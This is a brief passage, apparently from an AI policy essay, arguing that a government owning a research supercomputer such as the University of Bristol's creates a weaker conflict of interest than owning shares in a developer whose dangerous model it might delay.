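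Owning a research supercomputer creates a much weaker conflict of interest than owning shares. The University of Bristol would lose no money if the British government delayed the release of a dangerous model, but a government with shares in the model's developer might lose some.
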